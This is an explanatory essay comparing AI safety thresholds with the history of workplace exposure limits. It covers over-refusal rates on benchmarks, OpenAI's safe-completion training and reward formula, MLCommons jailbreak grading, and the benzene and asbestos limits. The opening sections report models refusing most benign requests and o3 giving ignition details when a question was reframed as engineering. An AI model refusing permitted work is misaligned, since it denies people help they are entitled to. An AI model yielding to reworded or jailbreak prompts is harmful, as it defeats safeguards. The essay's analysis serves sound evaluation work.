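|---|---|
| Full answer | 52.8% |
| Partial answer | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| No usable response | 1.3% |

The refusal rate is 30.2 percent if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3 percent if partial answers and unusable responses count too. Measuring over-refusal therefore also requires a cut-off. Some of these refusals may be right, because the set includes risky requests.

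The clearest evidence of over-refusal is that three models refused more than half of the benign requests, which the researchers wrote to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of the benign requests but only 51.9 percent of the borderline ones, whereas a model that refuses according to risk would be expected to refuse more of the borderline ones. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1 percent of requests at every risk level, so it avoided over-refusal but hardly distinguished between safe and risky work.

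Models can also refuse more often when a question arrives in another form, such as audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses harmless queries that seem harmful to test models that accept audio. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2 percent of them on average, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 percent. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background, so missing context probably explains some of the refusals.

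### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. Its earlier method taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show why that works badly for dual-use questions, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained with the earlier method, for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered fully when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

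The safe-or-unsafe labels were applied to requests, although the possible harm lay in the answers. In biology, for instance, the same question can lead to a general explanation that may be harmless or a detailed procedure that is dangerous. A developer who has to choose between answering and refusing such questions will block useful explanations or allow some dangerous procedures.

OpenAI's new method, safe completion, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with

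r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy has s = 1, one with a borderline, low-severity violation falls in between, and one with a severe or definite violation has s = 0. A refusal can also earn a good score for helpfulness if it explains itself well and suggests something useful.

Under OpenAI's formula, a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, so adding more dangerous detail doesn't increase the model's reward. This fixes a problem with the delivery robot's binary cost, which gave the robot no incentive to limit its speed once it was over the speed limit.

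Multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) can still reward a small violation. Suppose a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.7, while a more cautious one has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The full answer scores 0.7 and the cautious one 0.6, so training favours the answer that slightly breaks the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but this formula lets helpfulness make up for minor violations. The safety score also combines severity with certainty, since a definite violation can score 0 without being severe.

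OpenAI also had to change its policy on wrongdoing. The old version focused on whether a user asked for advice or instructions, and the new one focuses on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information would normally be allowed.

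Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completion. An automated grader judged answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the smaller model, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it roughly unchanged on benign and malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activities. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

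Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The table gives the share of answers they judged safe and how often they found each model's answer more helpful. The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties.

| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
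| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Both of these safety measures are still binary. The automated grader had to mark borderline answers safe or unsafe, and the main result reduced the human reviewers' four grades to two. In the full grades, the share of answers that reviewers considered clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and was half as high for GPT-5 as for o3.

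Yuan and colleagues also used a model to grade the severity of unsafe answers. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5's. If both models had given the same number of unsafe answers, they would have looked equally safe in a plain count, despite this difference in severity.

These results support safe completion, but they come from the company that developed it. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is weak evidence about the method because the models also differ in design, training data and general ability. The graders scored answers separately, so the tests don't show whether a user could combine several permitted answers into something dangerous. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the change didn't solve over-refusal in biology. If OpenAI kept the method for that model, either the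 training or some other safeguard still led it to refuse many legitimate requests.

Another approach still classifies requests as safe or unsafe but changes how the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's internal activity while it writes, so that the model explains why it is refusing and offers a constructive alternative. This makes refusals more useful, but a harmless request misclassified as unsafe still won't get a direct answer.

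### Grades relative to other chatbots

A chatbot's budget can also depend on how other chatbots perform. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, uses this approach in a safety test that *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes as an industry standard. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, suicide, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. Each conversation has one prompt and one answer, and a group of specialised models marks the answer as violating or non-violating.

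The overall grade depends on the share of violating answers. MLCommons compares that share with the result of a reference system:

| Grade | Violating answers |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 percent of all answers |

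According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the reference comes from models that were among the safest it tested that had fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open licences. "Good" therefore means that a chatbot is competitive with what developers can currently achieve, not that someone has estimated the harm from the remaining violations and found it acceptable. If MLCommons chose safer reference models, a chatbot's grade could fall without any change in its answers. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, of fewer than 12 violations on the 12,000 private prompts in the official test.

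MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades a chatbot "Good" if it gives violating answers to between 7.7 and 23.1 percent of prompts, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4 percent. The benchmark uses both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Of the 39 systems tested, three were "Very Good" on ordinary prompts and none was "Excellent". On jailbreaks, 35 received a lower grade than on ordinary prompts, and none did better than "Good".

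In mid-2026, the benchmark's website still listed version 1.0 of the safety test and the draft version 0.5 of the jailbreak test. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in the first quarter of that year. The website also warned that the draft's automated graders made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

The five grades measure how often a system fails, not how severe its failures are. One violating answer about defamation counts as much towards the overall grade as one about indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons also publishes a separate grade for each hazard, so a company most concerned about weapons can check that grade. Within a hazard, however, a vague hint and a complete set of instructions count equally if both break the rules. Helpfulness does not affect the overall grade, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would presumably be graded "Excellent".

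Weighting the violations would mean deciding how much worse one is than another, and that choice can change which model looks safest. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures of desirable and undesirable behaviour, such as whether a model supports a user's own learning. The rankings changed when the researchers weighted the results differently.

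## How were occupational exposure limits set?

MLCommons grades a chatbot by comparing it with other chatbots. The experts who set workplace exposure limits said they based them on health instead, but critics later argued that many of the limits also reflected what industry could already achieve.

The earliest limits dealt with gases that could injure or kill within hours. In 1883 Max Gruber, of the Hygienic Institute in Munich, published experiments in which he exposed two hens and twelve rabbits to carbon monoxide for up to 47 hours over three days. He concluded that harm began at about 500 ppm, and certainly not below 200 ppm (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011, *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*). Slower diseases required different evidence, so investigators in South African gold mines compared miners' chest X-rays with dust counts.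 Their work led in 1916 to a limit of 8.5 million particles per cubic foot for dust rich in quartz. Through the 1930s, most limits for other substances still came from short animal experiments.

ACGIH set up its committee on exposure limits in 1941. In 1942 the committee published a table of 63 substances with limits that state agencies were already using, and warned readers not to treat them as recommended safe concentrations. ACGIH adopted its own first list in 1946, with 148 values according to an anniversary article in the trade magazine ISHN. The committee still compiled this list from existing sources, including its 1942 table and a 1945 list by Warren Cook, one of its early members. ACGIH called the values "maximum allowable concentrations" until 1956, when it renamed them "threshold limit values". In 1962 it published the first edition of the *Documentation*, which gives the reasons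 for each value.

The new name implied that the dose–response curve has a threshold. Herbert Stokinger, a government toxicologist who chaired the committee for much of the 1960s and 1970s, later explained this idea in *Concepts of Thresholds in Standards Setting* (1972). He wrote that every chemical causes some response at a high enough concentration, but that every chemical also has a concentration that causes none, however many eight-hour days a worker breathes it. He reasoned that the body breaks down and excretes small doses, and adapts to them, before they can do damage. He acknowledged that a 1970 symposium had not settled whether this holds for cancer and radiation, but the committee kept the premise. By 1968, it had set only 6 of 414 limits with cancer in mind.

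### From evidence to a number

In the simplest case, the committee looked for the highest concentration that had caused no harm and divided it by a safety factor:

limit = no-effect level ÷ safety factor

In a 1956 discussion, Stokinger gave the example of nickel carbonyl, a toxic gas. The committee tentatively judged 0.1 ppm safe, leaving aside cancer. Because nickel poisoning also raised the risk of lung cancer, the committee divided that figure by 100 and set the limit at 0.001 ppm.

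Most safety factors were smaller, typically 2, 5 or 10, and the committee used larger ones when it was less sure that the data applied to workers. Stokinger conceded that the factor made a limit a matter "of opinion, not fact". In 1972 he described the factors as "judgmental values" drawn from the members' long experience, with no fixed number for each type of harm. The factor for cyanide, which can kill, was at least ten times the factor for trichloroethylene, a solvent whose first effect is drowsiness. The committee never adopted a standard method, and Paustenbach and colleagues note that the *Documentation* rarely gave the factor, so readers usually couldn't check the committee's choices.

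The choice of factor can greatly change the limit. Paustenbach and colleagues give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency's limit for the solvent methyl ethyl ketone in outdoor air. The agency divided a no-effect level of 2,978 milligrams per cubic metre by 3,000, which gave a limit of about 1. They say total factors between 10 and 100 are not unusual for workplace limits, and dividing the same no-effect level by those would give a limit between about 30 and 300. Part of the gap is deliberate, since the public includes children and sick people who breathe the air around the clock. But Paustenbach and colleagues also think the agency's factor was excessive, and no experiment can settle that disagreement.

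Long-term animal studies suited to this method were scarce. Stokinger counted how many limits on the committee's 1968 list had been set by each method, leaving out those for dusts and vapours that the committee considered inert.

| Main basis for the limit | Substances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in industry | 157 | 38% |
| Analogy with a similar substance | 101 | 24% |
| Long-term inhalation by animals | 83 | 20% |
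| Experiments on human volunteers | 45 | 11% |
| Other animal tests | 28 | 7% |

"Experience in industry" ideally meant medical records for a group of workers and measurements of the air they had breathed. Analogy meant using the limit for another substance. When the Manhattan Project needed a limit for uranium, one of its doctors suggested using the limit for lead, 0.15 milligrams per cubic metre. Stokinger reports that years of research, costing $500,000, later found safe levels just above and below that figure.

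He told this story to defend what he called "educated guesses", which by his count accounted for about 9 percent of the limits on the 1955 list. He wrote that the guesses had proved remarkably accurate where good data had later appeared, but he described only two of these cases, uranium and hydrogen fluoride.

The limits also guarded against different kinds of harm. The committee set about 40 percent of the 1968 limits to prevent irritation and roughly half to prevent organ damage. Sulfur dioxide had a lower limit than the far deadlier hydrogen cyanide because the committee based the sulfur dioxide limit on irritation and the cyanide limit on poisoning. Exposure at half the limit therefore meant something different for each substance.

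Stokinger wrote in 1972 that, however desirable it might be to protect the most sensitive people, the safety factor had to stay "within the bounds of analytic and engineering practicality". This is hard to reconcile with ACGIH's current position that its committees consider only health.

### Who was outside "nearly all"?

ACGIH promised to protect "nearly all workers". It conceded in its booklet that a small percentage might feel discomfort at or below the limit and a smaller percentage might become ill.

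Stokinger was more specific about who these people were. Smoking could change a worker's response to asbestos or coal dust so much that the dust's threshold became irrelevant. The safety margin for trichloroethylene was small for the average worker and might not exist for a beer drinker. Workers used to sulfur dioxide had a margin of at least five, but newcomers had none.

Stokinger thought the limits gave little protection, if any, to people with certain inherited conditions. He recommended that employers test for these conditions before hiring and keep people who had them away from the substances concerned. He wrote that this would in effect make the TLVs "more inclusive", though it would do so by changing which workers were exposed, without reducing the concentrations in the air.

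### Checking the limits against their own evidence

Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, tried to find out how small the "small percentage" was by going back to the studies that ACGIH had cited. The 1976 edition of the *Documentation* covered 488 chemicals, and the limits for 225 of them were based at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport obtained 80 percent of the published studies behind those 225 limits, then excluded any with doubtful exposure measurements or unclear numbers of people. They did the same for the 1986 edition, but looked only for studies that appeared to include exposures at or below the TLV.

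The table shows their findings. The last two rows give r², the share of the variation in one quantity accounted for by a straight-line relationship with another. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Substances with usable data | 70 | 29 |
| Groups of people | 158 | 72 |
| People with adverse effects at or below the TLV | 17% | 14% |
| r², exposure as a multiple of the TLV and share of people with effects | 0.005 | 0.17 |
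| r², TLV and exposure measured in the studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

About one person in six or seven had adverse effects at or below the limit. If the limits had worked as ACGIH described, very few people would have had symptoms at those levels, and the share would have climbed as exposure rose above them. In the 1976 data, how far exposure was above or below the TLV was practically no help in predicting how many people it would harm.

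The overall percentages are not very reliable. The typical group had about ten people, but one group of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl made up more than two fifths of everyone at or below the 1976 limits. Only 4 percent of that group had effects, and excluding it would raise the overall share of people with effects from 17 to 27 percent. Many of the effects were also mild. In the irritation studies, 93 of 174 people had symptoms, but some of the 93 were volunteers in a test chamber who noticed a slight sting in the nose or throat. Where the limit was meant to prevent damage to health, 15 percent of people had effects.

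Roach and Rappaport drew their main conclusion from the last row. The TLVs correlated much more closely with the concentrations researchers had measured, mostly in factories, than with harm, and a typical TLV was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the studies cited for it. They inferred that the committee had chosen levels it thought industry could reach. The pattern could have other causes. Employers presumably keep more poisonous substances at lower concentrations, so limits based purely on health would also correlate with exposures. Selecting the 1986 studies for exposures at or below the TLV would also tend to strengthen the correlation.

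A simpler comparison avoids these problems. Roach and Rappaport found studies of people exposed below the 1976 limit for 28 substances, and compared the committee's stated reason for each limit with the findings of the study it cited. For 21 of the 28, the studies had reported adverse effects below the limit. For example, the committee recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm for chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but a study it cited had found slight bronchitis in 7 of 12 workers at lower concentrations. It recommended a limit of 100 ppm for acetaldehyde to prevent excessive eye irritation, although most of the 12 volunteers in one study had sore eyes at 50 ppm.

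Two more cases were arguable, and in five the committee and its sources agreed. By 1990 ACGIH had lowered three of those five limits.

The committee was sometimes open about the compromise. It set the limit for styrene at 100 ppm while noting that half the people exposed at that level had mild, temporary symptoms. Stokinger had argued in 1968 that long industrial experience could support "realistic" limits without large safety factors, because he said such factors led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes".

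Roach and Rappaport concluded that most threshold limit values (TLVs) may be guides to levels which industry had achieved, "but they are not thresholds". They advised employers to keep average exposure between a tenth and a quarter of the TLV. Safety-Gymnasium's speed limits are also based on what had been achieved, since its developers took them from how fast their robots had run.

### Evidence from the manufacturers

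Much of the industrial experience came from companies that made the chemicals. The United States had no federal regulation of hazards in general industry until 1971, and government scientists had little access to factories. Stokinger told a medical congress in 1968 that "the TLVs are industry's values" and that industry alone was responsible for producing data on its own products. He also complained that it produced far too little. In a 1965 review he had found that only seven chemical companies had contributed significant data for limits on new substances, which he called "pathetic".

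In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) searched the 1986 *Documentation* for unpublished letters, reports and other messages from companies. They judged that such material had been important for 89 substances and was the only basis for another 15. Together, these 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the list. They acknowledged that deciding what counted as "important" took judgement, and that other experts might have chosen a slightly different set of substances.

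They then tried to obtain the documents from ACGIH, government files and the companies, and found written copies of far less than half. Some of the information had reached Stokinger only by telephone. The *Documentation* reported that the rubber industry had observed no adverse effects from many years of breathing zinc stearate dust. When New Jersey's health department asked B.F. Goodrich, the source of that statement, for the evidence, the company replied that it had thrown the correspondence away and that nobody had carried out an organised study. For the solvent tetrahydrofuran, the committee preferred an unpublished DuPont study of four dogs to published reports of irritation, on the grounds that DuPont had used more animals.

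Company employees also joined the committee, from Dow Chemical in 1970 and from DuPont in 1972, and drafted limits for their own employers' products. Castleman and Ziem's follow-up paper, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994), used committee minutes to count more than 40 Dow products assigned to one Dow toxicologist and 20 DuPont products assigned to two DuPont employees. ACGIH answered that the full committee approved every limit. Castleman and Ziem doubted that full-committee approval was much of a check, because a single meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances and the members were unpaid volunteers with their own documents to prepare. In the late 1980s the committee's budget was $30,000 a year, mostly spent on travel and hotels.

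This is strong evidence of a conflict of interest, and of records that nobody can now inspect. It does not show that any particular limit was too high, since a company can be right about its own product. ACGIH's response did little to settle whether the limits were too high. It dropped the unpublished citations from the next edition of the *Documentation* and relied on published literature, but for 85 percent of the substances whose entries it revised in 1991, the committee had not re-examined the limit itself in the previous five years.

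### The defence

Supporters of the committee defended its limits. In 1988, in a passage that Roach and Rappaport quote, Stokinger wrote that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" among workers whose exposure stayed at or below the TLVs. Ernest Mastromatteo, who then chaired the committee, said that the limits were based on health and that published documentation had to support each one, but he agreed that they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers.

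Roach and Rappaport replied that if nobody had come to serious harm, it was odd that the limit had fallen from 500 ppm to 5 for vinyl chloride and from 100 ppm to 10 for benzene. Lowering a limit does not prove that anyone was injured under the old one, because a committee may become more cautious. But Stokinger's claim depends on someone having looked for injuries, and in cases such as zinc stearate nobody had done so systematically.

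Criticism also came from inside the committee. Castleman and Ziem report that Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and long-standing member, wrote to Stokinger in 1975 that most of the industry representatives had proposed limits well above the levels their own plants used.

Paustenbach and colleagues give a more moderate defence. They consider the early committee's methods reasonable for their time and the resulting limits generally protective, and they have "little doubt" that exposure limits have spared millions of people serious illness. They accept that Stokinger's claim is debatable for limits set before 1980 on substances later found to cause cancer. Their view is compatible with much of what the critics found, because a limit that brings exposures in dirty factories down to those in cleaner ones can prevent a great deal of disease and still fall short of protecting nearly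 all workers.

### From advice to law

Stokinger complained in 1968 that factory inspectors and lawyers were already treating the TLVs as exact boundaries between safety and danger.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 briefly allowed OSHA to adopt existing federal standards without public hearings or comment. Federal rules for government contractors already included the 1968 TLVs, so about 400 of them became legal limits for industry in general. In August 1971, OSHA reissued the rule with the numbers in its own tables and no reference to any ACGIH publication, according to *Senco Products, Inc*, a decision by OSHRC, the commission that reviews OSHA's penalties. An employer reading those tables would not have seen the warnings that ACGIH printed beside its list.

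ACGIH continued to revise its values every year, while OSHA had to take each change through a full rule-making procedure. By 1987, OSHA had completed 13 such rules, covering 26 substances. By then, ACGIH's list had lower limits than OSHA's for 234 substances and included another 168 that OSHA did not regulate.

In January 1989, OSHA tried to update its exposure limits all at once with the Air Contaminants Standard, which covered 428 substances and took most of its numbers from the latest TLVs. According to OSHA (1993), the standard left 51 limits unchanged and raised one, so it tightened or introduced the other 376.

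OSHA said it used ACGIH's list because no other was available for so broad a rule. Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport (1991), in *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*, showed that this was wrong. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body with a legal duty to recommend limits to OSHA, had published numerical limits for 160 substances. OSHA gave NIOSH six weeks to comment on the proposals. NIOSH objected that the new limits were too weak for 98 substances, and it had its own numerical recommendations for 50 of those.

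OSHA's limit was higher than NIOSH's in all 50 cases. The median ratio between them was 2.5, but the mean was 71.4 and the highest was 1,000. Seven substances, mostly chromium compounds and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), raised the mean because they had ratios of around 100 or more and accounted for about nine tenths of the sum of all the ratios. The median is a better guide to the usual gap, but only for disputed substances, because the comparison leaves out limits to which NIOSH had no objection. NIOSH also admitted that some of its recommendations were out of date, and it did not consider whether employers could meet them, which OSHA must do.

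Robinson and colleagues, one of whom had also written the critique with Roach, took the gap as further evidence that ACGIH had allowed for feasibility while claiming to consider health. Two committees could also reach different limits from health evidence alone, though a 1,000-fold difference would be surprising. Robinson and colleagues also wrote that 104 TLVs rested only on unpublished claims, which is an overstatement, because Castleman and Ziem had found this to be true of only 15.

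Even so, Robinson and colleagues called the 1989 rule an important accomplishment, given how slowly OSHA had moved before. But the rule did not survive challenges from both industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 7 July 1992 the court ruled that OSHA had not supported the standard with substantial evidence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). Judge Fay's opinion for the court objected to "mere conclusory statements" throughout the rule (Eleventh Circuit, 1992). OSHA had saved years of work by handling hundreds of substances at once, but the agency still had to justify each limit.

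The court struck down the whole standard, including limits that nobody had contested. Seminario, an AFL-CIO official, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the outcome was extreme, and that the unchallenged limits should have stayed in force. OSHA resumed enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993 (NOAA, *Introduction to Occupational Health*).

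Most of those limits are still the law. OSHA stated on its website in mid-2026 that it had issued most of its PELs shortly after the 1970 Act and had not updated them since. It had set new limits for only 16 agents under its full procedure. OSHA lists the old limits beside those of California, NIOSH and ACGIH, and recommends that employers consider using these alternatives, because exposures above some of the alternative limits may be hazardous even when they are legal.

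## Which exposure limits failed, and what was wrong with the proxy each time?

An exposure limit may be unsafe because it is too high, guards against the wrong disease, measures the wrong thing, or rests on studies of people unlike the workers it covers. All four faults appear in the histories of benzene, asbestos, lead and beryllium, and committees sometimes kept a limit for decades after contrary evidence appeared. Because these cases are notorious, they can't be used to estimate how often limits fail.

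### Benzene and the slower disease

In *Leukemia and Benzene*, Snyder (2012) traces the first warning to 1897, when a Swedish professor described nine women who worked with benzene in a tyre factory. They had what doctors now call aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells, and four died. Blood counts could fall within a few months of first exposure, whereas leukaemia might take years to develop. Doctors who examined benzene workers therefore saw the blood disorders first, and early committees set their limits with those disorders in mind.

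The table shows the main eight-hour limits.

| Date | Body | Limit (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ACGIH | 100 |
| 1947 | ACGIH | 50 |
| 1948 | ACGIH | 35 |
| 1957 | ACGIH | 25 |
| 1971 | OSHA | 10 |
| 1978 | OSHA | 1, later overturned |
| 1987 | OSHA | 1 |
| By 1988 | ACGIH | 10 |
| 1997 | ACGIH | 0.5 |
| 2004 | European Union | 1 |
| April 2024 | European Union | 0.5 |
| By 2025 | ACGIH | 0.02 |
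| April 2026 | European Union | 0.2 |

ACGIH's first limit for benzene was too high even to prevent blood disorders. Infante, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, cites two poisonings that doctors reported in 1939, one at less than 25 ppm and one at less than 10 ppm. In 1946 ACGIH set the limit at 100 ppm. Two years later the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published a review which concluded that the only absolutely safe level was zero, because some workers fell ill while others beside them had normal blood. The API then recommended a limit of 50 ppm or less.

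In 1976, ACGIH still listed 25 ppm as its exposure limit for benzene, although the legal limit was already 10 ppm. It described 25 ppm as low enough to prevent serious blood changes. Roach and Rappaport checked that claim against a study of 47 rubber-coating workers who breathed an average of 18 ppm, and six of them had low haemoglobin.

Doctors described a case of leukaemia in a benzene worker as early as 1928. *Benzene and leukemia* (Belingheri, Fustinoni and colleagues, 2019) credits the Italian physician Enrico Vigliani with the first systematic review of such cases, in 1938. In 1962 benzene glue poisoned dozens of shoe workers in Vigevano and killed several people, including a child. Hundreds of workers went on strike, and in 1963 Italy banned benzene as a solvent, so its parliament did not have to decide what concentration was safe.

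In 1974 the American agency NIOSH acknowledged a "distinct possibility" that benzene caused leukaemia but left the 10 ppm limit unchanged, because every known case had followed very high exposure. Three years later Infante, Wagoner and colleagues published *Leukaemia in Benzene Workers*, the first study to follow a defined group of benzene workers over time. The workers had made Pliofilm, a rubberised food wrap, in Ohio in the 1940s. By 1975 their risk of leukaemia was five times that of the comparison groups, and their risk of dying from myeloid or monocytic leukaemia was ten times as high.

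### The 1980 ruling

OSHA responded to the Ohio study with an emergency limit of 1 ppm in 1977, which a court blocked, and a permanent one in 1978. The API challenged the permanent limit in a case that reached the Supreme Court, and Justice Stevens reviewed the evidence in detail in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980).

A main weakness of the study was its exposure estimate. NIOSH had told OSHA that the Ohio workers had generally breathed between 0 and 15 ppm, which was wrong. *Accurate low-dose exposure assessment of benzene and monoaromatic compounds by diffusive sampling* (Zaratin, Boaretto and colleagues, 2023) puts typical levels in that era at 10 to 100 ppm or more. The study was therefore strong evidence that benzene causes leukaemia, but much weaker evidence that it does so at 10 ppm.

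Only one study directly addressed low exposures. Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and the three men appeared never to have breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm of benzene. Dow's researchers did not attribute the deaths to benzene, because the men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and nobody in the more heavily exposed groups had died of leukaemia.

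OSHA did not think it needed such evidence. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen has no safe level and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. It had asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. An industry witness used a dose–response curve to calculate that lowering the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm would prevent at most one leukaemia death and one other cancer death every six years. OSHA rejected the curve but said it could not construct its own.

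Five of the nine justices voted against the 1 ppm limit, though not all for the same reasons. Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call driving a car unsafe. OSHA had to show that existing exposures posed a significant risk before it could lower a limit. He also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own reasoning that no exposure was safe, since it exempted workplaces below 0.5 ppm from monitoring and applied the 1 ppm limit to industries that could go lower.

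The Court left OSHA to decide how large a risk was significant, but suggested that a reasonable person might well object to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. According to Infante, OSHA has since treated one extra cancer case per 1,000 workers, over 45 years of exposure, as significant. The ruling made the exposure limit depend on a second cut-off, for how much risk counts as significant.

In 1987 OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit that the Court had rejected, this time with a risk estimate to support it. That estimate also showed how much feasibility had shaped the limit. Infante reports that about 10 in every 1,000 workers would still die of leukaemia after a working life at 1 ppm, ten times the level OSHA called significant.

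Other estimates for the same exposure run from 0.02 to 54 deaths per 1,000. The lowest covers only two types of leukaemia, while the highest includes lymphoma. Infante, who calculated the highest, distrusts the low ones because they draw on years for which the company had removed the records of some workers who died. That is a serious objection, although Infante led the original study and so has a stake in the argument. The risk is hard to dismiss on any of these estimates except the lowest.

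The delay between 1978 and 1987 probably caused deaths, but the number is uncertain. Infante and a colleague estimated an eventual 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* gives a range of 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths. It counts about 9,600 workers exposed to between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 exposed to more than 10 ppm. Those 370 were over the old limit too, so any deaths among them would reflect poor enforcement as well as a weak rule.

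### Benzene below 1 ppm

Since then, researchers have found harm at lower and lower doses. *Exposure to benzene at work and the risk of leukemia* (Khalade, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2010) combined nine studies that estimated each worker's cumulative exposure. Workers exposed to less than 40 ppm-years had 1.64 times the leukaemia risk of the reference groups. The risk was 1.90 times as high between 40 and 100 ppm-years, and 2.62 times as high above 100. Someone who worked at the American legal limit for just under forty years would be in the lowest of these exposure groups.

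Yoon, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *A brief review of relationship between occupational benzene exposure and hematopoietic cancer*, note that early studies found excess cancer only above 200 ppm-years, while recent ones find it at 0.5 to 1. They suspect that the older studies compared heavily exposed workers with others who had also breathed benzene, which would hide part of the risk. The figure fell because researchers could detect risk at lower exposures, not because the risk itself changed. The lowest figure comes from a single group of Australian workers, in which those with 0.5 to 1 ppm-years of exposure had 2.27 times the risk of those with less (95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 4.54).

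ACGIH once expected a benzene limit of 25 ppm to prevent the older endpoint, serious blood changes. But *Leukemia risk assessment of exposure to low-levels of benzene* cites a study that found fewer white blood cells and platelets in workers exposed to 1 ppm than in unexposed workers.

European experts have since turned to an earlier sign of harm from benzene, chromosome damage in workers' white blood cells. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee estimated that the lowest level causing this damage was 1 ppm, applied a combined safety factor of 20, and proposed a limit of 0.05 ppm. After review by an advisory committee on workplace safety, a 2022 directive set the limit at 0.2 ppm, four times as high, with an intermediate step at 0.5 ppm. Zaratin and colleagues also describe a parallel industry review that proposed 0.25 ppm and argued that no significant cancer risk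 remains at that level.

The European committee used much the same method that ACGIH used in the 1950s but started from a different effect, chromosome damage, which can appear long before leukaemia. ACGIH has gone further than the Europeans. Gradient (2025), a consultancy, notes that after ACGIH's latest 25-fold cut, from 0.5 to 0.02 ppm, workplaces that met the old limit may not meet the new one.

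Countries lowered their legal limits for benzene at very different speeds. Finland allowed 25 ppm in 1960, 10 in 1972, 5 in 1981 and 1 in 2000, according to *Managing Exposure to Benzene and Total Petroleum Hydrocarbons at Two Oil Refineries*. South Korea lowered its limit from 10 to 1 ppm in 2003. The American limit is still 1 ppm, although OSHA lists it beside NIOSH's recommendation of 0.1.

### Asbestos and what the microscope counts

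Inspectors enforced the benzene limits by measuring benzene itself, but the first American limit for asbestos applied to dust of every kind, not just asbestos. The US Public Health Service proposed this limit, 5 million particles per cubic foot of air (mppcf), in 1938.

| Date | Body | Limit | What the limit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | US Public Health Service, proposal | 5 mppcf | All dust |
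| 1946 | ACGIH | 5 mppcf | All dust |
| 1968 | ACGIH, recommended change | 2 mppcf or 12 fibres/cm³ | All dust, or fibres |
| By 1976 | ACGIH | 5 fibres/cm³ | Fibres over 5 micrometres long |
| 1970s | Denmark | 2 fibres/cm³ | Fibres |
| 1994 | OSHA | 0.1 fibres/cm³ | Fibres |
| 2009 | European Union | 0.1 fibres/cm³ | Fibres |

The study behind the 1938 figure aimed to prevent asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017). Most of the workers studied had been in the industry for less than five years, and only 12 percent for more than ten. Three people who had worked below 5 mppcf already had the disease. The researchers called the limit tentative, pending better data.

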